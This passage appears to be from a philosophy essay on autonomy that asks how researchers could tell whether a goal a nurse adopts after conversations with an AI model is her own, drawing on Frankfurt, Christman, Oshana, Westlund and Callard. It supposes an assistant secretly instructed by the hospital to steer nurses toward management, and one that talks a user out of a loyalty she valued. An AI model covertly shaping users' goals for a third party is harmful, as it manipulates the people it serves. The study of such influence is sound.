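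Suppose the hospital has refused the nurse study leave for the wound-care course three times. The assistant suggests that she may have outgrown bedside work, and by evening she agrees. She is happy with her new goal, and reading the transcript doesn't trouble her, so she would pass both Frankfurt's test and Christman's. But she might never have changed her mind if the hospital had granted the leave. Researchers could test this by offering paid study leave to a random half of the nurses who had dropped the course after a refusal. If the nurses dropped it because they had learned that it didn't suit them, few should go back to it.

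*Relational* theories of autonomy give such circumstances more weight. Some treat social conditions as causes that help or hinder a person's ability to reflect, while others make them part of what autonomy is. For example, Marina Oshana holds that autonomous people must have real power over the important choices in their lives. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, recounts Oshana's comparison of two submissive housewives who endorse their role through the same psychological process. One lives in a society that gives her no way out, and Oshana considers her less autonomous.

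This approach can detect a problem the person doesn't feel. *The Social Dimension of Autonomy* argues that domination can limit people's control over their lives even if they don't experience it as domination. Suppose the hospital is short of managers and has instructed the assistant it supplies to encourage experienced nurses to apply. The nurse might think and feel exactly as she would after talking to an independent assistant, but her employer would have much more power over her plans than she realizes.

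Khader gives the example of Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour who straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and asserts herself indirectly because this makes colleagues see her as competent. If autonomy requires fair conditions, Lydia has less of it than colleagues who face no such expectations, even if she understands her options perfectly and chooses the best one. Khader worries that powerful people could use this conclusion to justify overruling the choices of people like Lydia. Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, responds to the common charge that relational accounts invite paternalism.

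A purely social test would also be a poor way to measure an assistant's influence. The hospital's rules are the same before and after the conversation, so the test would give the same result for the nurse's old and new goals unless the assistant is a means of control.

Andrea Westlund's version would be easier to use in a study. She thinks autonomous people are disposed to answer for their commitments when others challenge them, even if the criticism doesn't persuade them. Researchers could ask a sceptical colleague to question the nurse about management while she has no access to the assistant. But a confident defence would not prove that the goal is her own, because people in the choice-blindness experiments fluently defended choices they had never made.

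### Aspiring to a value one does not yet hold

These tests are hard to apply to someone who is still learning to value something. Callard (2018) calls this learning *aspiration* in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. Her example in *Proleptic Reasons* is coming to appreciate classical music. A beginner suspects that the music is worth knowing but can't yet hear why. Her present values don't fully justify the effort, and she would understand the full justification only after succeeding.

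The nurse might similarly suspect that leading a team is worthwhile without being able to explain why. She might expect little enjoyment, give vague reasons and borrow the assistant's phrases. Her answers to a self-concordance questionnaire could then make management look like a bad fit, when she is only beginning to learn to value it. Callard says aspirants do work they don't always enjoy, and sometimes pretend, even to themselves, that they enjoy it.

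Callard expects aspirants to depend heavily on mentors at first and then less and less, like a child learning to ride a bicycle. In her view, aspirants must come to understand a value themselves, unlike patients, who can leave medical knowledge to their doctors. Researchers could therefore check whether the nurse gradually becomes able to explain, without the assistant's help, what is good about managing. It would be a bad sign if, after six months, she still had to ask the assistant why she wanted the job.

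This check has limits, because a recruit to a cult may also work hard, borrow other people's phrases and eventually need no prompting. Callard explains how acquiring a new value can be a person's own achievement, but researchers would need another test, such as Christman's, to tell a good mentor from a manipulative one.

Callard's argument also helps explain why the nurse's earlier goals are not automatically more authentic. If her January goals had authority just because they came first, her goals from the previous January would have more, and so on back to childhood. Outside influences also shaped her January goals. She wanted the wound-care course partly because all her colleagues had taken it.

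Earlier judgements sometimes deserve more trust than later ones. A smoker who has carefully decided to quit has good reason to trust that decision over what he thinks during a craving. Similarly, the nurse's January list deserves more trust if she wrote it when she was well informed and under little pressure.

### The circularity of later approval

A conversation that changed the nurse's goal may also have changed the values she uses to judge that change. Asking her a year later whether she is glad her goal changed therefore might not settle whether the new goal is her own.

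Suppose she rates the course and management from 0 to 10 on career advancement and on patient contact. In January, advancement counts for 30% of her overall judgement and patient contact for 70%. A month of conversations with the assistant reverses these weights.

| | Advancement | Contact with patients | Overall, January weights | Overall, later weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wound-care course | 4 | 9 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
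| Management | 9 | 3 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

In January she would have disapproved of the change, and now she approves of it. Both judgements are correct by the values she held at the time. If the assistant caused the change in weights, it also caused the approval, so her approval cannot show that the influence was legitimate. Using the January weights instead would assume that her earlier values were the right ones. Callard describes a similar difficulty in judging one's own values: when someone asks whether something she values is really valuable, the fact that she values it already biases her answer.

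Regret is usually more informative than approval, because influence that changes a person's standards tends to make her approve of the result. Approval means more if it rests on experience that the assistant didn't control. For example, a nurse who has managed a ward for a year knows about the budgets and rotas. But she may also have adapted to a job she can't easily leave, so even her approval is imperfect evidence.

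### Transcripts, time away and earlier preferences

Showing the nurse the transcript is the closest practical version of Christman's test, because she can judge her goal knowing how she came to have it. A transcript doesn't show what the assistant left out, so someone who knows the job should add the missing facts. Even a full account may not be enough. In a note to *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman observes that conditioning could be so strong that a person would keep identifying with a desire after learning where it came from.

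Asking people about a goal again after time away from the AI removes its daily encouragement, which helps meet Christman's requirement that reflection be free from distorting influences. But some effects can outlast a break, like the changed moral ratings in the experiment by Teng and colleagues. A goal that fades may also still have been the person's own, since a beginner who loses her mentor may give up something she would have come to love.

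Later conversations can't influence preferences that people stated beforehand. Researchers could ask about standards as well as goals. Before she first uses the assistant, the nurse could say what would be a good reason to leave bedside nursing, and whether she wants an AI to suggest goals she hasn't mentioned. If she says that she would leave only for a job with more teaching, then her earlier standards support the change if the chance to train junior staff later persuades her, but not if status does. But people can't write good standards for values they haven't discovered yet.

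These methods have different weaknesses, so their results are more convincing when they agree. They still can't eliminate the circularity, and Christman notes that someone could coherently manipulate another person's entire life. But an assistant that the nurse uses for a few hours a week has far less control than that. She also talks to patients, colleagues and her sister, and many of her standards will have come from them. In most cases, the circularity should weaken the evidence from later approval without making it worthless.

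### Four sets of results

The table applies the three main tests to invented results for four different nurses.

| Results | What they support | Frankfurt's test | Christman's test | Relational test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI suggested the goal. She remembers this, and still endorses the goal after six months and after reading the transcript. | The AI's suggestion led to a goal she accepts | Her own, if she wants the goal to guide her | Her own, if nothing has distorted her reflection | Her own, if she is free to refuse or quit |
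| The AI suggested the goal. She feels strong ownership and remembers it as her idea. | She is wrong about the origin, and her endorsement is unknown | Unclear until researchers ask whether she wants the goal to guide her | Unclear until she learns where it came from | Depends on her options and who controls the AI |
| The goal was her idea. She feels guilt but little conviction, and works on it only when the AI checks. | She is acting under pressure | Not her own, if she would rather guilt didn't move her | Not her own, if she wants to be rid of the goal | Doubtful, especially if stopping would cost her something |
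| She dropped a course after the hospital refused leave, and endorses management. Offered leave, she returns to the course. | She had adapted to limited options | Management was her own while she wanted it to guide her | Probably her own, unless thinking about the refusals made her reject it | Not fully her own, mainly because of the hospital |

In the second set of results, false memories of who suggested a goal do not by themselves show manipulation, because none of these tests requires people to remember where their goals came from.

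On Callard's account, people who are learning to value something may show little conviction and need reminders, like the nurse in the third case. If she has some sense of what is good about the goal and needs fewer reminders each month, she may be learning to value it. If only guilt keeps her going, the original reading is more likely.

In the fourth case, the tests disagree even though all the facts are known, so better measurement would not help. Researchers have to choose a standard, and the choice should depend on what they want to know. Under the philosopher Uma Narayan's much less demanding standard, a normal adult's choice is autonomous unless she has a serious impairment or someone literally coerces her. All four nurses would probably pass. This standard is sensible for deciding when a government may override someone's choice, but poor for deciding whether an assistant gives good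 advice, because almost any persuasion would pass.

### Is ownership an individualist ideal?

Many people proudly take up goals because their family, religion or community expects it. They may find it odd, or even selfish, to ask whether a goal is really their own. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* raises a version of this objection about the Women's Mosque Movement in Egypt. The movement's participants aim to perfect their moral capacity, and the paper argues that theories centred on self-government, including Oshana's and Westlund's, can't make sense of this ideal.

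The usual reply is that autonomy is not the same as independence. On Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts, a person can autonomously choose a life of obedience, care or tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Narayan's discussion of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community of women in India who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They recognize that this limits their education and movement, but they value the modesty and social standing it signifies. By Frankfurt's and Christman's standards, living by an inherited norm doesn't make their choice any less their own.

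Self-determination theory makes a similar distinction. Under the theory, a person can fully accept a goal that came from her parents. Quirin and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which reduced autonomy, such as acting out of guilt, had similar effects in individualist and collectivist societies. This is evidence against the idea that only Westerners suffer when they act under pressure. But it doesn't show that people everywhere regard self-government as an ideal, so it doesn't fully answer the objection about the Mosque Movement.

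The objection also reveals a problem with the measures. Suppose a nurse wants to become a manager partly because her parents hope she will, and she is glad to honour their wishes. On a scale from 1 to 7, she rates her identified reason 7, her intrinsic reason 4, her introjected reason 2 and her external reason 7, because somebody else wants her to do it. Her self-concordance score is (7 + 4) − (7 + 2) = +2. If her parents had no opinion and she rated the external reason 1, it would be +8. The scoring counts her parents' hopes as pressure, although she embraces them. Researchers could avoid this mistake by asking whether she wants her parents' wishes to influence her, which is close to Frankfurt's question.

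An assistant could make the same mistake. If it encouraged her to set aside her parents' wishes and decide for herself, her external rating might fall, which would raise her score. A researcher might conclude that the assistant had helped her find a goal of her own, when it had talked her out of a loyalty she valued.
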